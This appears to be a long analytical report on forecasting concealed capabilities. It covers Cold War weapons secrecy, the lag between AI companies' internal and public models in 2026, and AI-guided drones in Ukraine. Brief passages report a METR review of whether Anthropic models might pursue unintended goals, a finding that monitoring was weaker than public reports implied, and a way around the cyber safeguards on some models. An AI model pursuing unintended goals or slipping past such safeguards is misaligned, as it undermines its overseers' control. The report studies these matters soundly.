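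Green and Long give Cold War examples of a capability worth concealing and one worth revealing. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It would have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness it exploited quite easily, so Green and Long see concealment as the obvious choice. In 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have had to pay for new procedures and encryption, a change their air defence forces were likely to resist.

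In a third case, the rival did respond. American forces in the 1960s were very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who developed countermeasures, and the United States took years to regain even part of the ability.

The owner of a secret capability can often reveal part of it and hide the rest. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could convince rivals that it can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the missile's technical details secret. He adds that secrecy can also make a weapon less effective, because crews who never practise with it under realistic conditions may use it badly. Mahnken gives an extreme example from the 1860s, when France developed an early machine gun in such secrecy that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. The gun made almost no difference in the war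 against Prussia.

Revealing a capability may also help it spread. This risk is at issue in *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog respond to Green and Long, who reply. Green and Long's conditions concern whether a rival can counter a capability, but a state might reveal a weapon that its main rival can't stop and still regret it when other countries copy the idea. Their framework partly accounts for this risk, since a capability that is already common has less left to spread. But the risk makes the case for revealing a new technology weaker than the two conditions alone suggest.

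### How the United States revealed stealth aircraft

The best-documented case of concealment followed by disclosure is probably the F-117, an American attack aircraft designed to be very hard to detect by radar. The idea was never much of a secret. Aviation Week reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying companies to design such an aircraft, and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced the technology publicly in August 1980. But the Pentagon did not say that it was building aircraft for service. The F-117 became operational in October 1983, and the Pentagon did not confirm that it existed until November 1988. Before then, a toy company sold a model of the "stealth fighter" that looked almost nothing like the real aircraft.

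A forecaster who read the newspapers in 1980 would therefore have known roughly what was coming, but could have gone five years without knowing that the aircraft was ready for use. There may be plenty of public evidence that a secret capability is possible, but very little that it is finished.

The air force nearly used the F-117 against Libya in 1986. According to Mahnken, it held back because the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to reveal that the aircraft existed. This looks very much like Axelrod's threshold. The United States first used the aircraft in combat in Panama in 1989, a year after announcing its existence, and then used it extensively in the 1991 Gulf War.

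However, domestic politics strongly influenced the timing of the two announcements. Brown spoke during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling another bomber. The programme would also soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter's of playing politics, waited until just after the 1988 election. A forecaster who inferred a strategic message from either date would have been at least partly wrong.

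Twelve days after the F-117 announcement, the air force displayed the B-2, a much larger stealth bomber that had not yet flown. It had ranked security above performance, schedule and cost, and secrecy added perhaps 10–15% to the price. Some members of Congress suspected that the Pentagon was using secrecy to avoid scrutiny, and in 1986 the air force had responded by publishing the overall cost. Large projects are hard to hide completely because they need money and political support. A capability that a few people can find by testing software needs much less of both, so it is easier to hide.

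Mahnken presents stealth as a success for selective disclosure, and notes that Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service. It's hard to know how much of this the aircraft caused. The Soviet Union had already been spending heavily on air defence for decades. The rise also began while the F-117 was officially secret, so if the Soviets were responding to stealth, they must have learned of it from the 1980 announcement, press reports or spies.

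States can also put on a demonstration before a weapon is ready. *Signals of Strength*, a 2020 article by Evan Montgomery, examines this practice. Mahnken describes a particularly dubious example from 1983 and 1984, when the United States tested an interceptor meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. The organisers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit, but the first three attempts missed by too much. For the fourth, they did without the explosives and lit up the target so that the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily. The interceptor hit, and officials reported a success. The Pentagon later abandoned the deception programme, partly because discovery would have damaged its reputation for technological superiority.

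The fourth interceptor did hit a missile, so the test showed that a hit was possible. But it would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge how well the system would work in a war.

### Showing a capability during a crisis

A crisis raises the value of a secret weapon in battle, but also the value of frightening the other side. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, 2024) presents a mathematical model of crisis bargaining from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the model, revealing a secret capability is rational in three situations.

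A much stronger state can reveal a secret capability instead of applying military pressure when its rival doesn't realise how much weaker it is. If the two sides are about equal and the rival is taking a risk, showing a new weapon may make that risk look worse and allow time to negotiate. A state that has performed badly in another war can use a new weapon to make up for the damage to its reputation. Jensen expected Russia to show off more new capabilities than the United States in the coming years because the war in Ukraine had lowered other countries' opinion of Russia's forces.

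Such displays work only if the rival notices the weapon and believes in it. Jensen wants governments to combine them with diplomacy and to study how the rival's intelligence services and leaders reach their judgements. The examples about Taiwan and the South China Sea are hypothetical. Jensen uses a model because states hide or exaggerate their power, which makes the historical record a biased sample.

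Mahnken is more sceptical about revealing a new weapon during a crisis. He argues that it is unlikely to outweigh the political pressures already driving the conflict, and that revealing it in peacetime will probably work better. If Jensen is right, a state with an impressive secret often has a reason to show it before fighting starts, so silence during a crisis is some evidence that the state has nothing to show. That silence is weaker evidence on Mahnken's account. On either account, a state would be unlikely to reveal a capability like CANOPY WING, which its rival could counter as soon as it knew.

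### A company with a model to sell

Unlike an army, an AI company faces fairly constant stakes, because selling access to a model brings in money every month, so it is best to start at once. Selling access also doesn't stop the model from working. The company may lose its exclusive lead as rivals study and copy the model, but they are likely to catch up before long even if it keeps the model private, as the separate discoveries of the cryptographic weaknesses suggest. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, persistence is not much higher than stealth, so there is little to gain by waiting.

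A company also has a reason to reveal a model that meets Green and Long's conditions. If a better model is already in training, the company can replace any advantage it loses by revealing the first. It can publish test scores and keep the training method secret, much as Holmes recommends for missiles.

An important exception is that a company can use a model without showing it to anyone. Using Stuxnet or the F-117 put the secret at risk because the enemy was the target. A company that has a model write code or run experiments internally takes much less of a risk, so the model's stealth is nearly as high as its persistence. Under the formula, the company should then use the model immediately, and outsiders see nothing. A company with a powerful model would surely use it but might not release it, so the lack of a release doesn't show that the company has no such model. Whether it also sells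 the model depends on whether the revenue is worth more than the help it gives to rivals.

The stakes may also change over time. If a company believed that the first to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently, that prize would be far larger than its other stakes, and it might give up years of sales to protect its lead. We can't tell from the formula whether the prize would outweigh investors' pressure to show revenue.

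A law-abiding company can't profit from breaking into other people's computers, so it has little reason to save a discovery that is useful mainly for attack until a crisis. It may want to warn people, get the flaw fixed, or take credit. But if it tells a government first, the government may have good reason to wait, because it has much more at stake in a crisis than at other times. A forecaster should expect the company to say something fairly soon, unless the government persuades it not to, and should treat the government's silence as much weaker evidence than the company's that nothing has been found.

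## How far AI companies' private models run ahead of their public ones

The history of Claude Mythos, the model revealed by Anthropic's leaked files in March 2026, is unusually well documented. According to Anthropic's system card, a report of the model's test results, employees began using an early version on 24 February. The company had seen signs of unusual ability during training, and for the first time it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The leak came 30 days after employees began using the model. In April Anthropic published the system card and offered the model, for defensive work only, to organisations that maintain important software.

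The public first got access to a Mythos-class model on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes Fable as a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research. The release lag was therefore about three and a half months for most of what Mythos could do. The lag for its full hacking skills had not ended, because only approved partners had access to them.

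### Seven dated cases

Few other models have such a clear record. The table below gives the dates for seven. Except where the table says "inferred", the developer stated each date or journalists reported it at the time.

| Model | Capability existed by | Public learned of it | Public got access | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Voice Engine | Late 2022 | March 2024 | Selected partners only in March 2024 | More than 15 months |
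| o1 | About November 2023 (inferred) | September 2024, after rumours | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | December 2024 | December 2024 | April 2025 | At least 4 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | No clear date | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 3.5 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | No release planned in August 2026 | No end date |

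OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 gives August 2022 as the end of training. Early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been trying it since February without knowing that it ran on GPT-4, which Microsoft confirmed on the day the model launched.

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI built it in late 2022 but described it publicly only in March 2024, when it said it was holding back a wide release because of the risk of misuse. By then the system had been producing ChatGPT's preset voices for months, and users had no way to tell from those voices that it could also imitate their own.

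The olympiad model's lag is unknown for a different reason. AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI meant to hold the model back for months. But a company can build the same techniques into later products without ever releasing the original model, so the lag may have no definite end.

Only four of the seven cases have both a start and an end date, and their lags are seven, ten, four and three and a half months. Four models are too few to establish a trend, though the later lags look shorter. A model released after three weeks rarely gets written about, so the well-known cases probably overstate the usual wait. But the average also leaves out models that are never released, since they have no lag to measure.

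The America First Policy Institute estimates that AI companies' private models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. It gives no calculation, but it was arguing that the government should see these models, so a larger number would have helped its case. The figure is also close to Buck Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months for the value of a company's private information, though he was measuring something broader.

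The public often learns about a model well before getting access to it. People knew about Mythos eleven weeks before they could use Fable 5, and about o3 four months before its release. In such cases, the delay before a model is reported matters more to a forecaster than the delay before it is released. Someone who followed the news in April 2026 could have taken Mythos into account without using it.

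### ChatGPT was mostly new access

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 is probably the most famous surprise in AI, but it does not belong in the table because developers could already pay to use closely related models. OpenAI said at the time that it had built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. Members of the team told Will Douglas Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, that the same basic models had been available for almost a year.

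OpenAI had trained the model further on conversations, which made it better at following instructions and answering follow-up questions, and had made the product free and simple to use. These changes mattered a great deal to users, but most of the knowledge and writing ability that amazed people had been on sale for months. Someone who had tried the earlier models would have learned little about AI's abilities from the release, though its popularity was good reason to rethink how many people wanted AI.

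OpenAI did have a much stronger model that day, since GPT-4 had finished training three months before. But nothing about ChatGPT's launch showed this.

### What the mathematics results show

In 2026 companies began publishing mathematics done by their unreleased models. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing exceptions, in six papers dated 4 December. The main result comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 2 December, Google DeepMind had published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of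 the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the work to a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

These results are unusually good evidence of what private models can do. A company can choose a flattering benchmark or rehearse a demonstration, but it can't get a false proof past a proof checker. The OpenAI result therefore shows that, no later than 4 December 2026, the company had a model that could at least settle a major open problem in topology.

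The results show much less about how far that model was ahead of the public ones. Testing that would require giving the best public model the same problem, with as much computing power and expert help, and seeing whether it failed. A public model might have solved it if anyone had spent enough. A published proof also doesn't show how many other problems the private model failed to solve.

Human help also complicates estimates of what private models can do. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. It is harder to tell from the proof what Claude could have done alone than what it could do with a professional mathematician.

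The lead may also differ between fields. A model can practise mathematics with a checker that immediately verifies its proofs, whereas an experiment in biology may take weeks. Unreleased models have found cryptographic weaknesses, but cryptography is fairly close to mathematics, so these findings provide little evidence about the lead in other fields.

Companies can publish results like these very quickly. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. The company published the proof eight days later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result brought the company prestige, and nobody could use it to attack anything. A company would want to show off its model whether it planned to release it in two months or never, so the mathematics results are little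 help in judging whether the private lead is large or small.

### Why some models wait longer

Some delay before release is unavoidable. The America First Policy Institute notes that engineers need weeks to teach a new model to refuse harmful requests, build the systems that serve it to customers, and reduce its running costs. Cost was apparently a factor with Mythos, which the leaked draft that Nolan read described as expensive to run and not ready for general release.

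Safety concerns can widen the gap between private and public models by months. Anthropic says it held Mythos Preview back largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. The delay was temporary, and by December a later version of Astra was among the strongest public models.

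The companies also fear being copied, but they can sell a model while keeping its training method secret, and competition and the need for revenue push them to sell.

Leaks let the public learn about private models sooner, but not necessarily use them sooner. The Mythos leak did not give anyone access to the model, and if anything it drew attention to the dangers that made the company cautious.

Model 2 is the hardest case to explain by ordinary delay, because Anthropic had no plans to release it when the company's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed it in August. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and doesn't intend to sell. That may be the whole explanation. But employees were using Model 2 "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. This is compatible with the arrangement that one of Field and colleagues'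 participants described, in which a company keeps a strong model private and uses its outputs to train cheaper ones.

Stix and colleagues predicted something like this in 2025. They expected companies to keep a growing number of systems for internal use only, possibly for the systems' entire working lives. They reasoned that AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so if a model can do some of their work, the leading company can widen its lead. It may then cut back on public releases to protect that lead.

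The first part of this seems to be happening. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff each wrote eight times as much production code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80% of it, though more code does not mean proportionally more progress. The second part is less clear. Anthropic is known to have withheld one model, but it has kept releasing others.

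Stix and colleagues also point out that an internal model may lack the safeguards and restrictions of the public version. The private lead can therefore be wider than the difference in age between the internal and public models suggests. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a public version of Mythos that it had deliberately made worse at hacking. An employee with the unrestricted model could do things that a customer could not, even though both were using more or less the same system.

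### The US government and the June releases

Until 2026, developers almost always decided when to release their models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for the US government to test powerful models first. Agencies can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners often get a model before the public does, so officials might see it well before its public release. The agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Treasury, use classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models qualify, so outsiders will not know exactly what a model must be able to do.

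The order may not lengthen the release lag much. A company already spending two months testing a model can let the government test it at the same time. The lag grows if officials find something that worries them, or if a company feels unable to refuse a request.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government showed it could also reverse a release. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign person could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Officials had learned of a way to get around the safeguards on the models' cyber skills. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, calling the problem narrow, and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The company then disabled both models for all customers but left its older Opus 4.8 available.

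Commerce allowed selected partners back on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access on 1 July. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access for 19. A forecaster tracking the best publicly available model would have seen AI get worse in mid-June, although no model had lost any ability.

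The controls named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The America First Policy Institute mentions reports of a successor to Mythos that finished training in late June and that the controls did not cover. If so, foreign employees barred from Mythos 5 could legally have used a stronger model that the government knew little about. The think tank calls this a loophole and wants companies to disclose any model that matches or beats their best, at any stage of development.

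The order says it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These interventions also make it less clear who counts as the public. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no publicly released model that Europeans had to wait for in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier for them than European regulation.

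### Who sees an unreleased model

Thousands of employees may use a model before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Selected customers and partners often get access next. The files that Anthropic leaked included plans for a retreat at an English manor house where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Government testers also had access to Mythos Preview. GovAI lists two OpenAI systems, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, that selected organisations could use under similar programmes.

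In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an independent research group, test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could leave the project silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, although forecasters would want them.

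According to the America First Policy Institute, the US government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model.

People who have seen private evidence sometimes reach different conclusions from those who haven't. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended them to have. After reading the internal version of the report, their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. The Next Web's *Anthropic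 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the public version entirely omitted one incident that was highly informative about the models' alignment.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the report, without the wider access that METR got later. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public report had said that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's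 indicators.

The public statement was accurate, but someone who read only that might have imagined a figure of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, using private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster with full access would therefore have been better informed but still uncertain.

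In both reviews, the public version was more reassuring than the private one. The reviews covered only two sections of one company's report, and Anthropic discloses enough for people to notice the difference. If a company published no risk report, reviewers would have nothing to compare.

### The private lead beside the open-model gap

For a sense of scale, Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

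If private models are two to three and a half months ahead of public ones, and open models are another four to seven months behind, a new capability takes six to ten and a half months to get from inside a company to a free download. Two months is a short lead compared with the seven months that OpenAI kept GPT-4 private. If a company waited seven months today, open models might already match its model in most respects by the time it was released, unless the secrecy had slowed the open models' development.

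Shlegeris's estimate of how far ahead private models usually are fits these figures better. The known lags are months, not years, and the two longest that ended began before 2024. The public learned of Mythos and Model 2 within about a month of their earliest recorded dates. Delaney and Acharya predicted in AI Frontiers that the gap could widen, but there is no clear sign that it has when measured in months.

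But if progress speeds up, private models that are the same number of months ahead will have a larger lead in capability, so Delaney and Acharya may turn out to be right about the size of the private advantage even if release lags never grow.

They were also right that some systems would stay private. Anthropic judged Model 2 only slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall and weaker in some areas, and Axios reports that the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. But on a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Private models' lead may be largest in AI research, where a company has the most to gain from keeping a model to itself.

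For general abilities, a forecaster in December 2026 could reasonably assume that the best private models are two to four months ahead of the public ones. That range is too narrow for cybersecurity and biology, where companies may give the public a weakened model or none, and for AI research, where even the developers are unsure how capable their models are. Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its assessment of those abilities than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

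## Drones in Ukraine: hidden capability or wartime learning?

The view that war creates capabilities more often than it reveals them rested largely on drones that people fly by hand. Since 2023 Russia and Ukraine have also been using drones partly controlled by software, which newspapers tend to lump together as "AI drones". With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and the software steers the drone to it over the last part of the flight, without a radio link. With full autonomy, the software also chooses the target. Terminal guidance developed mostly in public, and some of its failures were captured on video. The history of full autonomy is much less clear, and includes a test that the public learned of about two years afterward.

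### How jamming defeats a pilot

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, or FPVs. A camera on the drone sends live video by radio to the pilot, who sends steering commands back the same way. Jamming means broadcasting noise on the frequencies that carry these signals. If the noise is strong enough, it breaks up the picture or blocks the commands, and the drone flies off course or crashes. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months in a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024, came away "a bit disillusioned", according to Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

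Terminal guidance takes over from the pilot near the end of the flight:

1. **Approach.** The pilot flies towards the target area using the video link. Some drones can also find their own way by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain.
2. **Target lock.** The pilot picks out a vehicle, say, in the video and tells the software to lock on. The software stores what that part of the picture looks like.
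3. **Tracking.** In each new frame, the software searches for the patch that best matches the stored image. It keeps updating the image, because the vehicle looks larger and may turn as the drone gets closer.
4. **Steering.** The software measures how far the vehicle is from the centre of the picture and turns the drone to bring it back.

A small computer on the drone does the tracking and steering. Once the pilot has locked on to a target, jamming the radio link makes no difference, because the drone no longer needs to send or receive anything.

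The hard part is often seeing the target early enough. If a hypothetical camera has a 90-degree view and a picture 640 pixels wide, the picture spans a kilometre at a distance of 500 metres, and a six-metre vehicle covers about four pixels. At 100 metres, the vehicle covers about 19. "Jack", a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, explains in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels across. A better camera would help, but few armies want to put an expensive one on a drone that is destroyed when it attacks.

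Terminal guidance also can't help if the link fails before the pilot has found a target, because the software has nothing to lock on to. In the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Pilots therefore struggled to keep contact with their drones from launch. The risk of losing the link early gives both armies a reason to want software that can find a target by itself.

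### When software picks the target

Under full autonomy, software instead of a pilot chooses the target to lock onto. It compares the objects in view with the types of target in its training data, gives each object a probability of being a target, and attacks when that probability passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold means the drone misses fewer tanks but attacks more tractors and friendly vehicles.

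It is hard to know how well this works. Merlin Hipp, whose German company works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its model could identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure is the model's confidence in its own answers, not the share that are right. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that good pilots could spot, including tanks standing in fields.

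The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Kateryna Bondar used this definition in a March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She found that Ukraine had no legal definition of its own, and that Ukrainians often used "autonomous" for any unmanned system with some basic automatic functions.

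Loosely worded reports of drone autonomy can mislead a forecaster by years. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that drones had hit a moving vehicle "in fully autonomous mode". The ministry meant that the pilots let go of the controls after the drones had locked on, and it stressed that a human still decides whether to strike. An entry in the OECD's online database of AI incidents, *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), described the same drones as capable of "autonomously detecting and striking moving ground targets" and left out the human decision. Someone counting such entries could easily mistake an announcement about terminal guidance for the arrival of full autonomy.

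### From half a percent to thousands of strikes

Both armies had been working seriously on machine vision, the software behind target lock, since at least mid-2023. Russia introduced it later that year on the Lancet-3, a drone that crashes into its target. The software didn't work very well. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. By February Western experts were questioning how automatic the drone was. Ukraine demonstrated its own machine-vision drones in March.

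In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. But CSIS estimated that drones with autonomous navigation succeeded around 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for those without. A unit could therefore often hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Bondar summarised this as a three- to fourfold improvement, although the ranges imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times.

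These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems. A drone that landed within a "reasonable radius" of its target could also count as a success. Still, even half the claimed improvement would have been a strong reason to buy more. The claimed improvement was the best public clue that AI guidance might soon matter, and a forecaster who looked only at the 0.5% would have missed it and concluded that the guidance hardly mattered.

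In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw". It usually worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target, and the software had trouble following moving targets. The manufacturer said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Three months earlier, Bondar had reported that software could recognise targets in combat at an average of one kilometre. The two may have been describing different drones, but either account alone would have misled a reader.

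Both armies had also found an easier way around jamming. A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin cable that carries its video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, and these drones were simple enough to mass-produce immediately. AI guidance spread slowly partly because this cruder solution was available, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken the slow spread for proof that the software would never work.

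The Institute concluded that talk of an immediate revolution was premature, and that AI drones were unlikely to replace ordinary FPVs "over the coming months". That forecast was reasonable, but it was badly out of date a year later. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (January 2026), summarising a New York Times report, described drones on both sides that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack by themselves. According to Axe, small FPVs began getting AI targeting on a large scale in 2025. In the spring of 2026, fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began relentlessly hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

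Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reported for the defence publisher Janes that by September Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Even a bare majority would mean about 5,000 AI-guided Hornets in a quarter, roughly twice the rate at which Ukraine bought AI drones of all kinds in 2024. Janes relied on one unnamed defence source, so the exact number is uncertain, but it is consistent with Axe's account and with the defence ministry's statement that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

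A tenfold rise in about eight months means doubling roughly every two and a half months. But the ministry didn't publish the starting number, and the growth could have come from buying more drones as well as from better software.

The ministry's test provides more direct evidence of better software. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. Six of the seven companies that took part scored at least two hits in three attempts. In May 2025 a manufacturer had said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at that distance, and sixteen months later locking on from 500 metres was the minimum for passing a procurement test. The test drones were fairly large multirotors, so they may have carried better cameras than the FPVs he was describing, and targets are easier to hit on a test range than on a battlefield.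 Even so, this looks much more like engineers solving a known problem than like an army revealing a capability it had kept in reserve.

### The "Terminator mode" test

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that fully autonomous drones had already killed people. At a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, he described a test in which ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the Russian lines in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode". In this mode, they searched for targets and attacked them with no connection to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

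Nobody watched the attack, because the drones sent back no video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The area was on a heavily contested front, where artillery or an ordinary drone could also have killed the soldiers. The later flights could at best show what had been destroyed, not how the software had chosen it.

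It isn't clear how much Kokhanovskyy knew firsthand. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the drones as his and says his company has not repeated the trial. But according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, he said a Ukrainian military unit ran the test and he wasn't there. Both could be true if the unit used his company's drones, in which case he would know what the software was designed to do but would have heard about the results from someone else.

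The date of the test is also uncertain. Most accounts follow Kokhanovskyy's statement that it took place about two years earlier, which would be mid-2024. But Glavnoe places it near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar "during counteroffensive operations". Ukraine's best-known counteroffensive near Bakhmut was in 2023, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, Sept. 16, 2023* (2023) describes a Russian brigade defending against it from late June of that year. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a smaller counterattack in 2024, or he may have misdated the test by a year, in which case the capability might have been hidden for about three years instead of two.

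He also had an interest in the story, because a maker of such weapons benefits if people believe they already work. As Small Wars Journal noted in June, he wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomous targeting, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need a human only at the last step. But he also said that his side had never used the system more widely, and someone inventing a story to sell weapons would be unlikely to include that.

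Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because Ukraine officially maintains that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The government would probably stay silent whether or not the test took place, so its silence is very weak evidence either way.

Forecasters most need to know why the project stopped. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports Kokhanovskyy's explanation that existing restrictions held it back. An academic who spoke to New Scientist thought the test must have shown that drones are more effective with humans in the loop. Ukraine could have fielded such weapons soon after deciding to change the rules if nothing else stood in the way, but it would also have needed better software if the drones performed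 badly. The complaints about machine vision in 2025 make it hard to believe that the rules were the only obstacle.

If the test happened, it also shows how much expert interviews can miss. Bondar spoke to dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers and concluded in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", mainly because the technology was not ready. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen people before the test became public and reported that fully autonomous weapons didn't exist yet. But one interviewee, a developer known as "Walrus", said both sides already had the capability and did not use it widely. Bondar and the reporters were probably right about normal operations, even if they were wrong about tests.

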